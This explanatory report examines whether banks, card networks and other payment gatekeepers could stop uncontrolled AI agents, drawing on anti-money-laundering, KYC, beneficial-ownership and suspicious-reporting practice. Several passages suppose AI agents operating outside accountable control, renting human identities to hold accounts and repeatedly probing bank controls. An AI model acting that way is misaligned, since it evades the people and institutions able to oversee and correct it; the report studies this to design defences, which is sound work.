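# Enforcing rules through banks and payment firms, and whether it could reach autonomous AI agents

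## Enforcing rules through third parties

Governments often enforce a rule through firms that have not broken it. A bank must turn away a customer under sanctions, and an auditor must refuse to sign false accounts. Legal scholars call such a firm a gatekeeper, meaning a third party that can prevent another's misconduct by withholding a service and is legally responsible for doing so. Payment firms are obvious candidates because almost every business, lawful or not, has to move money.

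The same method might work on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on outside systems, including by paying for things. If a state banned some kinds of agent, or if some agents came to act outside the control of any accountable person or firm ("uncontrolled agents"), many of them would still need to buy things, such as computing power, from companies that expect payment. The firms that sell to these agents or carry their money might therefore be able to stop them. Most of the evidence comes from older targets: money launderers, sanctioned states, and merchants whom the card companies dropped.

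### Kraakman's four conditions

States usually enforce a rule by punishing whoever breaks it. In a University of Chicago dissertation on gatekeeper liability, Huang explains why punishment is not always enough. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model, a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, so a state could save on policing by setting enormous fines. But an enormous fine doesn't deter someone who can't pay it. The state then has to catch more offenders, which is expensive, and a firm that already deals with them can often detect the offence sooner and more cheaply than the police can. An uncontrolled AI agent would be extremely hard to punish, because no court could imprison it and it might hold no property that a court could seize.

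The standard account of when to enforce rules through third parties is *Gatekeepers*, by the legal scholar Kraakman (1986). He asked when the law should impose liability on people who could prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire workers without papers. He treated gatekeeper liability as a supplement to punishing wrongdoers directly and set four conditions for it, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes.

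Kraakman's starting point is "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter". If fines and prison already work, a gatekeeper adds cost for little return.

There must also be "missing or inadequate private gatekeeping incentives". A bank will block a stolen card without a law requiring it to, because fraud costs the bank money. But when a willing buyer pays a willing seller for something illegal, the bank loses nothing and earns a fee. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), an article on the ethics of gatekeeping, argues more generally that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services, and that they take on detecting misconduct unwillingly, as a sideline.

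The next requirement, and the hardest to meet in payments, is for gatekeepers who "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever "the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". A refusal does little if the wrongdoer can go to another gatekeeper, so its effect depends on how far the law closes off the alternatives. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) gives the example of a private auditor who declines to approve a fraudulent sale of securities. That may scare off one buyer, but unless the auditor has to disclose what it found, the seller can try another auditor. The New York Stock Exchange had the same problem on a larger scale. In the early 1900s it handled only a fraction of the share trading even in New York. Most deals took place in brokers' offices, in coffee houses and on the street, so a dishonest broker expelled from the exchange could still trade elsewhere. Federal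 law did not require every broker to register until 1983.

Finally, Kraakman wanted "gatekeepers whom legal rules can induce to detect misconduct at reasonable cost". A badly drafted rule can instead induce a firm to avoid looking for misconduct. Zittrain describes two American cases about defamatory messages that subscribers posted on online services. In 1991 CompuServe escaped liability because the court considered it a passive distributor with no reason to know what the messages contained. In 1995 a New York court held Prodigy to a stricter standard because it had tried to screen out objectionable material, and the court acknowledged that the company might now prefer to screen less. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling in 1996. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a similar "head-in-the-sand" habit among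 gatekeepers in corporate transactions. It discusses a proposal to make them report at a lower threshold of suspicion, with immunity for those who report in good faith.

In judging whether the cost of gatekeeping was reasonable, Kraakman counted both the gatekeeper's wage bill and the burden on innocent third parties, such as strain between a firm and its honest customers. Huang relays a related warning from the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani that if gatekeepers can't tell good clients from bad ones, heavier liability raises the price for everybody and drives away the good clients.

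### Refusing and reporting

Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers, who withhold something a wrongdoer needs, from whistleblowers, who tell the authorities and rely on them to stop the wrongdoing. In Zittrain's summary, Kraakman also distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and steer what the client does.

Payment firms play each of these roles to some extent. A bank acts as a bouncer when it checks a name against a sanctions list, and as a whistleblower when it reports a suspicious transfer. Its account managers may come close to chaperoning a large corporate client, but banks rarely chaperone the holder of a basic current account.

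The difference matters because changes in the state's own enforcement affect the two duties differently. Huang considers a case where the state raises penalties for offenders but catches fewer of them, so that overall deterrence stays the same. A firm whose job is to stop offences then has less reason to try, because its own failures are less likely to be discovered when fewer offenders are caught. The heavier penalty does not offset this if the law does not punish offences that the firm cuts short. A firm whose job is to report offences could have either more or less reason to do so. Its failures are also less likely to be discovered, but each report deters more because the offender faces a heavier penalty. A government that tries to save money on police by relying on banks could therefore cause the banks to check less.

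### How far private firms already enforce public rules

Kraakman's gatekeepers were peripheral to the economy, and their business was checking and certifying. Van Loo argues that American regulators have since made firms central to the economy police other businesses, and he calls these firms "enforcer-firms". The Federal Trade Commission has required Facebook to oversee app developers, the Environmental Protection Agency has required BP to audit its drilling contractors, and the Food and Drug Administration expects drug companies to make sure their suppliers and outside laboratories follow the rules. The enforcer-firm usually carries out this duty through contract terms that let it inspect the other business and drop it for violations.

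The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that protects borrowers and account holders, held a bank responsible for a call centre's sales practices in its first enforcement action, in 2012. The call centre sold add-on products to Capital One's cardholders. Some of the sales staff departed from the bank's script and described the products as free, though customers paid about $140 million for them over two years. The CFPB faulted the bank's supervision rather than its script, fined the bank $25 million and barred it from recovering the fine from anyone else.

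Citibank went beyond a script and reviewed recordings of its telemarketers' calls. The telemarketing firm knew which calls the reviewers would hear and used its misleading pitch on the others. In 2015 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $35 million. A check is almost useless if its target can predict it, and that will matter for software that can test a bank's controls repeatedly.

Regulators like this arrangement partly because firms have more staff to check compliance. By Van Loo's figures, Goldman Sachs alone employed about 950 compliance staff in 2016, while the CFPB group that examined Goldman, Citibank and many other large banks had 416 people. But firms' compliance staff may do the work for show. A Federal Trade Commission lawsuit uncovered an email in which a health-care company reassured a telemarketer that the written reprimands it had just sent were there "so nobody can say that I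 never told them lol".

Van Loo thinks the enforcer-firm has one clear advantage over an auditor. An auditor is paid by the client it checks, and that client can take its business elsewhere, whereas the enforcer-firm is usually the paying customer, or at least a partner the other side needs to keep. Payment firms resemble both. A bank, like an auditor, earns its money from the account holders it is supposed to police. But a shop that loses access to cards may lose most of its sales, and few companies run card networks. In every case, the enforcer-firm's main sanction is to stop dealing with the offender. Van Loo points out that this is narrow compared with a regulator's powers, since the offender can still deal with other firms.

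### Where a payment can stop

Payment firms act as gatekeepers mainly because of two bodies of law. One is anti-money-laundering (AML) law, which requires financial firms to identify their customers, monitor payments and report any suspicion of criminal money. National AML laws largely follow standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that also lists countries that fall short of those standards.

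Sanctions forbid dealings with named people, companies or governments, and a bank must block or reject any payment involving one of them. Sanctions usually bind only firms within the sanctioning state's jurisdiction, though foreigners with no link to that state can also face secondary sanctions.

When a customer pays $40 by card for server time, the hosting company's website passes the card details to a payment processor. The processor sends a request to the acquirer, the bank that gives the merchant access to card payments. The acquirer forwards it to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, and the network routes it to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment within seconds. The money moves later, from the issuer through the network's settlement system to the acquirer and then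 to the hosting company, minus fees.

Five firms could have prevented that sale. The hosting company can turn the customer down, and the processor or the acquirer can drop the hosting company. The network can bar a merchant, or a whole line of business, through the rules that bind its member banks. The issuer can decline the payment or cancel the card. The issuer knows the cardholder and the acquirer knows the merchant, but the payment request usually contains little more than an amount, the merchant's name and a code for its line of business. No one can tell from a card number alone whether a person or a program entered it, although some banks and merchants have begun to block AI agents.

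A cross-border transfer passes through different institutions. Suppose a furniture importer in Kenya owes $20,000 to a manufacturer in Vietnam. The importer's bank in Nairobi has no account with the manufacturer's bank in Hanoi, but each holds dollars at its own correspondent bank in New York, a bank that gives foreign banks access to its currency by keeping accounts for them. The Nairobi bank sends its correspondent a payment instruction over Swift, a cooperative that carries messages between banks. The correspondent takes $20,000 from the Nairobi bank's account and pays it through a dollar clearing system to the Hanoi bank's correspondent, which credits the Hanoi bank. The Hanoi bank then credits the manufacturer.

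Any of the four banks can refuse this payment. Swift and the operator of the clearing system can also shut a bank out, which stops everything the bank sends through them. The two New York banks have probably never dealt with the importer or the manufacturer and know only what the payment message contains. But they must obey American law, so a rule made in Washington can stop a sale of chairs between Nairobi and Hanoi.

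A single refusal is enough along one such path, but having many firms that could refuse does not guarantee that one will. Van Loo cites evidence that public agencies with overlapping responsibilities are less likely to act, partly because each feels less pressure, and he expects firms that share a supplier to rely on one another's checks in the same way. For example, an issuer may assume that the acquirer has checked the merchant, while the acquirer may assume that the issuer has checked the customer.

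### The cheapest-route rule

To stop a payment that could take several paths, however, the state has to close all of them. A payment rail is a system that moves money between parties, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain. An offender who can choose among rails will use the best one still open, considering fees, delay and the risk of losing the money. If the state closes that rail, the offender can switch to the next best one, so the closure adds only the difference in fees, delay and risk between the two.

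In an invented example of the rule, an offender can move money by bank transfer at a cost of 5 per 100 moved, by prepaid card at 8, or by cash courier at 12.

| Routes the state closes | Route the offender uses | Cost per 100 moved | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bank transfer | 5 | 0 |
| Prepaid card | Bank transfer | 5 | 0 |
| Bank transfer | Prepaid card | 8 | 3 |
| Bank transfer and prepaid card | Cash courier | 12 | 7 |

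The added cost stops an offender only if it exceeds the scheme's profit. If a scheme earns 10 for every 100 moved, and moving the money by bank transfer costs 5, the offender keeps 5. Closing bank transfers cuts that profit to 2, so the scheme continues. Closing prepaid cards as well turns it into a loss of 2, so the scheme ends. Closing only prepaid cards has no effect, however well the card firms do it, because the offender can still use bank transfers.

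The rule also limits what better monitoring of a single route can achieve. Suppose the bank's checks make the offender lose one payment in fifty. That adds 2 per 100 to the cost of bank transfer, bringing it to 7, and the offender keeps using it because prepaid cards cost 8. If the checks catch one payment in twenty, bank transfer costs 10 and the offender switches to prepaid cards. After that, the bank could double its compliance department without costing the offender anything more, while lawful customers would still be subject to every extra check.

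Real offenders switch routes less easily than this. They have to know that the next route exists, and it must have enough capacity for them. A courier with a suitcase can't replace a bank for someone who moves millions every week. A rush of displaced customers may also raise the next route's price or draw police attention to it.

Banks have their own reasons to cause this displacement. Huang describes two banks that both check customers to the degree that is best for society. If checks burden criminals more than honest customers, either bank gains by checking a little harder, because criminals then move to its rival. The rival does the same, and both end up checking more than is best for society, with no lasting advantage for either. Some banks instead leave a risky market entirely, as Huang reports of banks in the Caribbean.

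The easiest route still open may also involve no intermediary firm. Zittrain saw this happen with file sharing, where newer peer-to-peer programs did away with the central websites that courts had been able to shut down. He expected the pressure to move to software developers, whom governments might ask to write programs that could be recalled or altered after installation.

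## Identifying the customer and the owner behind a company

A bank can refuse a banned customer only if it knows who the customer is. Firms use know your customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what business they do. These checks start before the account opens and are much easier to do for a person than for a company.

### Opening an account

When a person applies to an American bank, the bank collects a name, a date of birth, an address and an identifying number, usually a Social Security number. It must then satisfy itself that the person exists and is the one applying. It may inspect a passport or driving licence, check the details against a credit bureau's file, or do both. It also checks the name against sanctions lists and asks what the account is for.

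The bank uses the answers to give the customer a risk rating. A teacher who wants an account for their salary will probably be rated low risk. A used-car dealer who expects large cash deposits will be rated higher, so the bank will ask for more evidence of where the money comes from. The rating also affects how closely the bank watches the account and how soon it reviews the customer's file. If the bank can't establish who the applicant is, it should refuse to open the account.

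A company has no passport, and its registration papers may name only a lawyer's office or another company. A bank therefore has to look for the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company. American banks had no general duty to do this until 11 May 2018, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements*. The duty comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that oversees American anti-money-laundering rules.

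The American rule has two tests, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026). The bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company, directly or through other companies. It must also identify one person with significant responsibility for running the company, even if that person owns no shares.

Suppose Ana owns 40 per cent of a haulage company and a holding company owns the other 60 per cent. Ben owns 70 per cent of the holding company and Carla owns 30 per cent. Ben's share of the haulage company is 70 per cent of 60 per cent, or 42 per cent, and Carla's is 18 per cent. The bank must identify Ana, Ben and whoever runs the business, but not Carla, because her share is below 25 per cent. If five siblings each owned 20 per cent of the company, the bank would have to identify only the person in charge.

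The bank collects and verifies the same details for each of these people as it does for a personal customer. This confirms that Ben exists, but not that he owns 42 per cent of a haulage company. On ownership, as the National Law Review explains, the bank may take the customer's word unless it knows of facts that reasonably call it into question. A dishonest company can therefore name a real person who has nothing to do with the business, and the bank will still have complied with the rule.

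After an account opens, the bank must keep its information about the customer up to date and monitor for suspicious payments. Until recently, it also had to identify a company's owners again each time the company opened another account, which added paperwork but not necessarily information. On 13 February 2026, FinCEN issued an order ending that requirement for all institutions covered by the rule, and NCUA's *FinCEN Order Amends Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) announced the change for credit unions. Covered institutions now have to identify the owners again only when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it.

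In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make this relief permanent. The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number as an owner's identifying number. The tax authority issues these numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number. Foreign owners could still use a passport or certain other government documents. The proposal would expressly allow banks to ask about an owner's immigration status when "risk indicators or supervisory concerns" warranted it. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) points out that the proposal defines neither term and that banks which ask could face discrimination claims. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

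### Testing the checks with invented customers

Many criminals who want to hide behind a company begin with a corporate service provider, a firm that forms companies for clients and often supplies them with an address or a director. The provider usually sells them a shell company, which has no real operations and exists to hold assets or sign contracts. International standards require these providers, like banks, to identify their clients, so the first check should happen before the company approaches a bank.

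The GT Group, a New Zealand provider, shows how little this can achieve. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* describes the prosecution of Lu Zhang, who had lent her name to one of its companies. A court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address, then discharged her because she knew nothing of any other crime. The rest of the GT Group's conduct was legal in New Zealand, although the group had also formed companies that laundered money for Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel.

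The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman wanted to know how common such lapses were. Governments bound by FATF standards had promised since 2003 to ensure timely access to the identity of shell companies' owners, but nobody had a good measure of whether providers checked. In 2011 and 2012 the researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries, and recorded whether each provider replied and what identification it asked for.

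The researchers varied the emails at random. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Another came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third had a background suggesting terrorist financing. Other emails kept the baseline customer but added a line, such as a mention of the FATF's rules or an offer to pay extra for confidentiality. If providers were following the rules, they should have demanded many more documents from the suspicious customers.

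Findley and colleagues found that providers did not ask for proper identification in 48 per cent of their replies, and asked for no identity documents at all in 22 per cent. Providers largely ignored even obvious warning signs. Telling them about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering them extra money made them less likely to demand certified documents.

Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. They found that firms in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, complied with the standards for identifying customers significantly less than firms in developing countries. The laxest providers were not on the islands that people associate with secret companies, and some of the governments that had pressed hardest for the standards were failing to enforce them at home.

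A customer who wants an anonymous company needs only one provider that asks for no documents. If 22 per cent of the providers that reply ask for none, and their replies are independent, the chance of finding at least one is about 71 per cent with five replies and 92 per cent with ten. So the average provider could become much stricter without making anonymous companies hard to find. The cheapest-route rule therefore applies to providers as well as to payment rails.

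The experiment recorded only what providers asked for by email, so some of those who asked for nothing at first might have demanded a passport before completing the sale. On the other hand, a real criminal would probably not volunteer a suspicious background, so the high-risk emails gave providers more warning than they would normally get.

A shell company is little use for moving money without a bank account. For the later test, reported in *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the researchers formed a dozen real companies around the world and sent thousands of emails requesting corporate accounts for them, covering all the world's internationally connected banks. Some of the companies looked like risks for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocuous. The researchers also varied the amount of money on offer.

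Banks are supposed to take a "risk-based approach", which means checking high-risk customers more strictly than low-risk ones. In practice, a customer's risk level made little difference to how often banks offered their services or properly identified the company's owners. Nielson (2021) reports that this result contradicted what scholars had predicted in the team's survey.

The amount of money on offer made just as little difference to the banks' replies, so simple greed is a poor explanation. If banks were weighing profit against the risk of a penalty, they should have replied more favourably to richer customers and less favourably to riskier ones. Findley and colleagues think banks may instead be following "organizational scripts", meaning staff handle every enquiry by the same routine whatever it contains.

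This suggests that the risk rating contributes much less than the rules assume, at least when a customer first makes contact. It doesn't show that banks will open an account for anyone, because a bank that demanded full documents from every applicant would also be insensitive to risk. A uniform routine burdens a lawful company as much as a front for a corrupt official. It can stop people who lack the right documents, but it is poor at detecting people who have them and are lying about what is behind them.

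### Registers of owners

A state can make it harder for companies to lie about ownership by keeping its own register. Companies report their beneficial owners to the government, and investigators, and sometimes banks or the public, can compare that report with what a company tells its bank. The register also relies on what companies report, but a company that lies to its bank has to tell the government the same lie for the two records to match.

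In the United States, Congress created such a register with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. Most existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to report. According to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026), a federal court blocked the law on 3 December 2024, an appeals court revived it on 23 December, and another panel of the same appeals court suspended it again on 26 December. The duty to report returned in February 2025, after a new administration had taken office.

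The administration then used regulation to abandon most of the register. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule of 26 March, exempted domestic companies. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report their owners, but not American ones. A final rule in August 2026 made the change permanent, and FinCEN said it would delete what Americans had already reported. In the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent called the duty a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and said ending it would not compromise national security.

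Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) summarises their case. The states say the original law covered more than 32 million companies and the new rule covers fewer than 30,000. They argue that Congress allowed the Treasury to make exemptions, but not to exempt more than 99.9 per cent of the companies it meant to cover. They say the Treasury acknowledged the risk of illegal activity without explaining why it was acceptable.

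The deletion may matter more than the exemption, because a court can reinstate a reporting duty more easily than it can recover deleted records. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026) gives February 2027 as FinCEN's target for completing the deletion. The states have asked the court to halt it while the case proceeds, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun.

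The Corporate Transparency Act is still valid. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review an appeal court's ruling that Congress had the power to pass it, as Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) reports. But for now, American companies don't have to tell FinCEN who owns them. Banks must still ask, but they have no comprehensive federal register to check the answers against. The register also didn't operate long enough to show how much crime it would have exposed, so both sides are arguing mainly from what they expect it would have done.

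European registers of company owners still exist, but fewer people can see them. A 2018 directive required European Union states to let anyone see who owned a company. A Luxembourg businessman and a company called Sovim objected, and the businessman argued that publication exposed him and his family to risks such as kidnapping and blackmail. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement, holding that general public access seriously interfered with privacy and went further than was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public within days.

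Authorities kept their access to the registers after the ruling, and banks could still use them to check customers. The court also accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. A 2024 directive wrote that principle into EU law and gave member states until July 2026 to put its main access rules into national law. Unlike with an open register, readers must apply first, which makes it harder to search thousands of companies for a pattern. An EU bank can check what a corporate customer says about its owners against an official record, which an American bank usually can't do for an American company.

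### North Korean workers and lent identities

Every check described so far depends on the person named on the account being the one using it. North Korea exploits this to raise money. In 2017 the United Nations Security Council ordered states to send home North Koreans earning money abroad, and American sanctions bar them from the US financial system. Yet thousands of North Korean programmers work remotely, mostly from China and Russia, for foreign companies under other people's names and send most of their pay to the government.

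The US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI said in a May 2022 advisory that some of these workers earned more than $300,000 a year each. In 2024 the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea estimated that the whole trade earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. Individual prosecutions provide firmer numbers. In December 2024 American prosecutors indicted 14 North Koreans over two companies that employed at least 130 such workers and earned at least $88 million in about six years. That comes to roughly $113,000 a year per worker if the staff stayed near 130, close to the $10,000 a month that managers allegedly told them to earn.

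The workers need help from people who can pass the checks honestly. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, kept laptops that employers had issued to people they thought were American staff, and received the workers' wages in her own bank accounts. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, took in more than $17 million and deceived 309 American businesses. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

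Better KYC at Chapman's bank would not necessarily have helped, because she was a real customer using her real name. The money coming in should have looked odd, since few people receive wages meant for dozens of others, but a bank can see that only by watching the account after it opens.

Other helpers lend their identities directly. In November 2025 three American men pleaded guilty in Georgia to letting overseas workers use their names to get jobs. One, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, and the other two received at least $3,450 and $4,500. Their known earnings were less than 5 per cent of the salaries employers paid through the scheme, which totalled about $1.28 million. In terms of the cheapest-route rule, hiring someone to get past the identity checks cost perhaps $5 for every $100 earned. A business that sells labour and has few other expenses can easily afford that.

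Workers can also rent accounts from brokers. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who pleaded guilty in November 2025, ran a website that offered accounts on freelance-work platforms and at money transmitters. Prosecutors said he had managed as many as 871 "proxy" identities. At that scale, a worker who loses one account can rent another, so closing accounts one by one adds a recurring expense but doesn't end the business.

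Most of the warning signs in the 2022 advisory appear only after the checks are over. The advisory told payment and freelance platforms to look for one account used from several countries within a short time, or for frequent transfers to Chinese banks. Employers have sometimes noticed first. KnowBe4, an American security company, reported in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a background check. Its security software flagged the new employee's laptop when it began loading malware. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" (homes or offices like Chapman's) in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts.

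Identity checks still gave prosecutors in these cases a person within reach. An American court cannot easily punish a programmer in Pyongyang or Shenyang, but it could imprison Chapman because the accounts were in her name. An uncontrolled AI agent that needed a bank account would also have to find a person or company to hold it. The threat of prison might deter many of the people it asked, but only if they understood what they were lending their names to, which Lu Zhang, the director in New Zealand, apparently did not.

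## Monitoring payments, reporting suspicion and the effect on crime

To notice something like the wages paid into Christina Chapman's accounts, a bank has to pick out a few odd payments among huge numbers of ordinary ones. It must then report them to the state.

### From a payment to an investigation

Suppose a nail salon tells its bank to expect about $8,000 in cash a month. One month the owner deposits $9,500 on each of six days. An American bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, so each deposit is just under the threshold. Splitting up cash to avoid the report is itself a crime, called structuring, and the bank's software has a rule to detect it.

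The software checks payments against rules like this one, and often against statistical models of how similar customers behave. It raises an alert when something doesn't fit. The money has usually moved by then, because banks do most of their monitoring for money laundering after the payment. If a payment matches a sanctions list, however, the bank holds it until someone clears it.

An analyst then looks at the alert. If the salon has just opened a second branch, the analyst will probably close the alert. If nothing explains the cash, the bank files a confidential suspicious activity report with the country's financial intelligence unit, which collects these reports for investigators. American banks normally have 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts, and they are not allowed to tell the customer about the report. *Money Laundering* (Levi and Reuter, 2006) points out that a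 bank often can't find out whether anything is wrong without interviewing the client, which would tip the client off.

FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit, keeps the reports in a database that 464 agencies can search. Most of the current counts come from its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). These counts start with reports and omit the alerts that come before them, so figures for alerts have to come from industry. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018).

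| Stage | Count | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed at 19 banks | about 16 million | 2017 | Bank Policy Institute (industry survey) |
| Suspicious activity reports from those banks | about 640,000 | 2017 | Bank Policy Institute (industry survey) |
| Suspicious activity reports from all American filers | 4.8 million | Year to September 2025 | FinCEN |
| Currency transaction reports | 21.5 million | Year to September 2025 | FinCEN |
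| Searches of the database | 63.9 million | Year to September 2025 | FinCEN |
| FBI arrests with a link to either kind of report | 5,957 | Year to September 2025 | FinCEN |
| FBI convictions with such a link | 2,795 | Year to September 2025 | FinCEN |

Even the number of reports is uncertain. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) also relies on FinCEN but gives 4.1 million for the calendar year, including 2.2 million from banks and credit unions. The two periods differ by only three months, which probably doesn't explain a gap of 700,000.

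It is even harder to say how many reports help to solve a crime. Criminal investigators at the American tax authority found reports about the main suspect in 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened in the 2025 fiscal year. But that figure includes currency transaction reports, which banks file for any large cash payment, however innocent, and which existed for two-thirds of the main suspects. A better measure is the share of investigations that began with a report, which was 11.7 per cent. About nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report, so banks' suspicions started roughly one tax-crime investigation in ten. Reports may also have helped some of the other investigations after they began.

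Studies that followed individual reports also found modest results. Levi and Reuter describe a 2003 study for the British government in which the accounting firm KPMG sampled reports passed on by the national intelligence service. At least 6 per cent had led to a prosecution, a seizure or some other success, and another 5 per cent were still being used in an investigation. KPMG couldn't trace the outcome of most of the reports. On the most favourable reading, a third had helped, mostly as background intelligence. Among banks that kept track in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4 per cent of its reports.

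### Why most alerts are false

Because criminal payments are rare, most alerts are false even when the software is good. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is illicit, and that the software catches 80 per cent of illicit payments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful ones. In a million payments, it then flags 80 of the 100 illicit ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 lawful ones. The bank gets 10,079 alerts, of which 80, or 0.8 per cent, are correct.

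Catching more illicit payments would hardly change this. Even if the software caught all 100, about 1 per cent of its alerts would be right. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the software wrongly flagged one lawful payment in 1,000 instead of one in 100, it would produce about 1,080 alerts, and 7.4 per cent of them would be right. But the usual way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before raising an alert, so the software would miss more illicit payments.

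A bank can also concentrate on accounts where crime is more common. If one in 1,000 payments by these customers is illicit, 7.4 per cent of the original software's alerts would be correct. This is the statistical argument for giving customers risk ratings, and it holds only if the ratings separate risky customers from safe ones.

Suppose the analysts dismiss 95 per cent of the false alerts and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the true ones. They would send the state 572 reports, of which 72, or about one in eight, would be right. The other 500 would concern customers who had done nothing wrong. Real banks can't do this calculation, because they rarely learn whether a report was right and almost never learn which criminals they missed.

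Payments by uncontrolled AI agents would probably be rarer than money laundering, at least at first. If one payment in a million came from such an agent, a detector as good as the one above would raise about 12,500 alerts for each agent it found. A bank would need a much more distinctive sign than unusual spending.

### When banks report too much

A bank risks a large fine if it fails to report a criminal payment, but if it reports a lawful one, it bears only the cost of filing. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) shows how this difference in penalties could make the reports worthless.

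In his model, a bank handles a payment that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the payment and learn whether it looks suspicious. It then decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank found the payment, and decides how hard to investigate on that basis. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

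A bank in this position will report even a payment that looks innocent if

*F × q × I > c*

where *F* is the fine, *q* is the chance that an innocent-looking payment is laundering after all, *I* is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, and *c* is the cost of filing a report.

As an invented example, suppose that one payment in 100 is laundering and that the bank's impression of a payment is right nine times in ten. Among 1,000 payments, 108 will look suspicious, and nine of those will be laundering. The other 892 will look innocent, and one of those will be laundering. Suppose also that filing a report costs $100, monitoring costs $1 a payment, and the government uncovers 1 per cent of unreported laundering.

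If the fine is below about $131,000, monitoring costs the bank more than it saves. Between $131,000 and $8.9 million, the bank monitors payments and reports only the suspicious ones, so one report in 12 concerns laundering. Above $8.9 million, reporting everything costs the bank less than risking a failure to report the one bad payment among the 892. Then only one report in 100 concerns laundering, the same as among payments in general, so the reports don't help the government identify laundering. In the model, prosecutions fall back to the level they would be at without any reporting, although the monitoring and paperwork still cost money.

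Takáts concluded from this that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder and a bank that fails to report is then more likely to be fined. He also proposed charging banks a fee for each report, since every report makes the others less informative. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that each bank would still have a reason to file fewer reports but banking would not become more expensive overall.

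The American record up to 2004 fits the model. By Levi and Reuter's figures, reports rose from 52,000 in 1996 to 689,000 in 2004. Fines rose steeply too, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". This evidence is weak because it covers one country over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, based partly on estimates that Levi and Reuter consider too poor to compare one year with another.

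Italian data provide a better test. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential records from the Bank of Italy and the country's financial intelligence unit to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities followed it with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to poor reports. So pressure on banks can produce useful information. But an inspection is much milder than a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars, and the model predicts that moderate pressure will help.

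The model also leaves out how investigators use reports. A report includes a written account of what the bank saw, and investigators often search for a name they already have. A million unnecessary reports about other people don't hamper that search, but they make it harder for an official to read incoming reports and decide which to pursue. Over-reporting therefore does the most harm when officials are looking for suspects nobody knew about, which is also where banks could help most. More recently, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) still described excessive reporting as a crucial problem for anti-money-laundering rules to fix.

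A bank also takes a risk if it reports much less than its rivals. Levi and Reuter describe Broadway National Bank, a small New York bank that attracted attention because it had filed so few reports. Its senior managers had been letting it accept deposits from drug dealers. Detecting this was a success for the authorities, but an honest bank could conclude that it is safer to file many reports.

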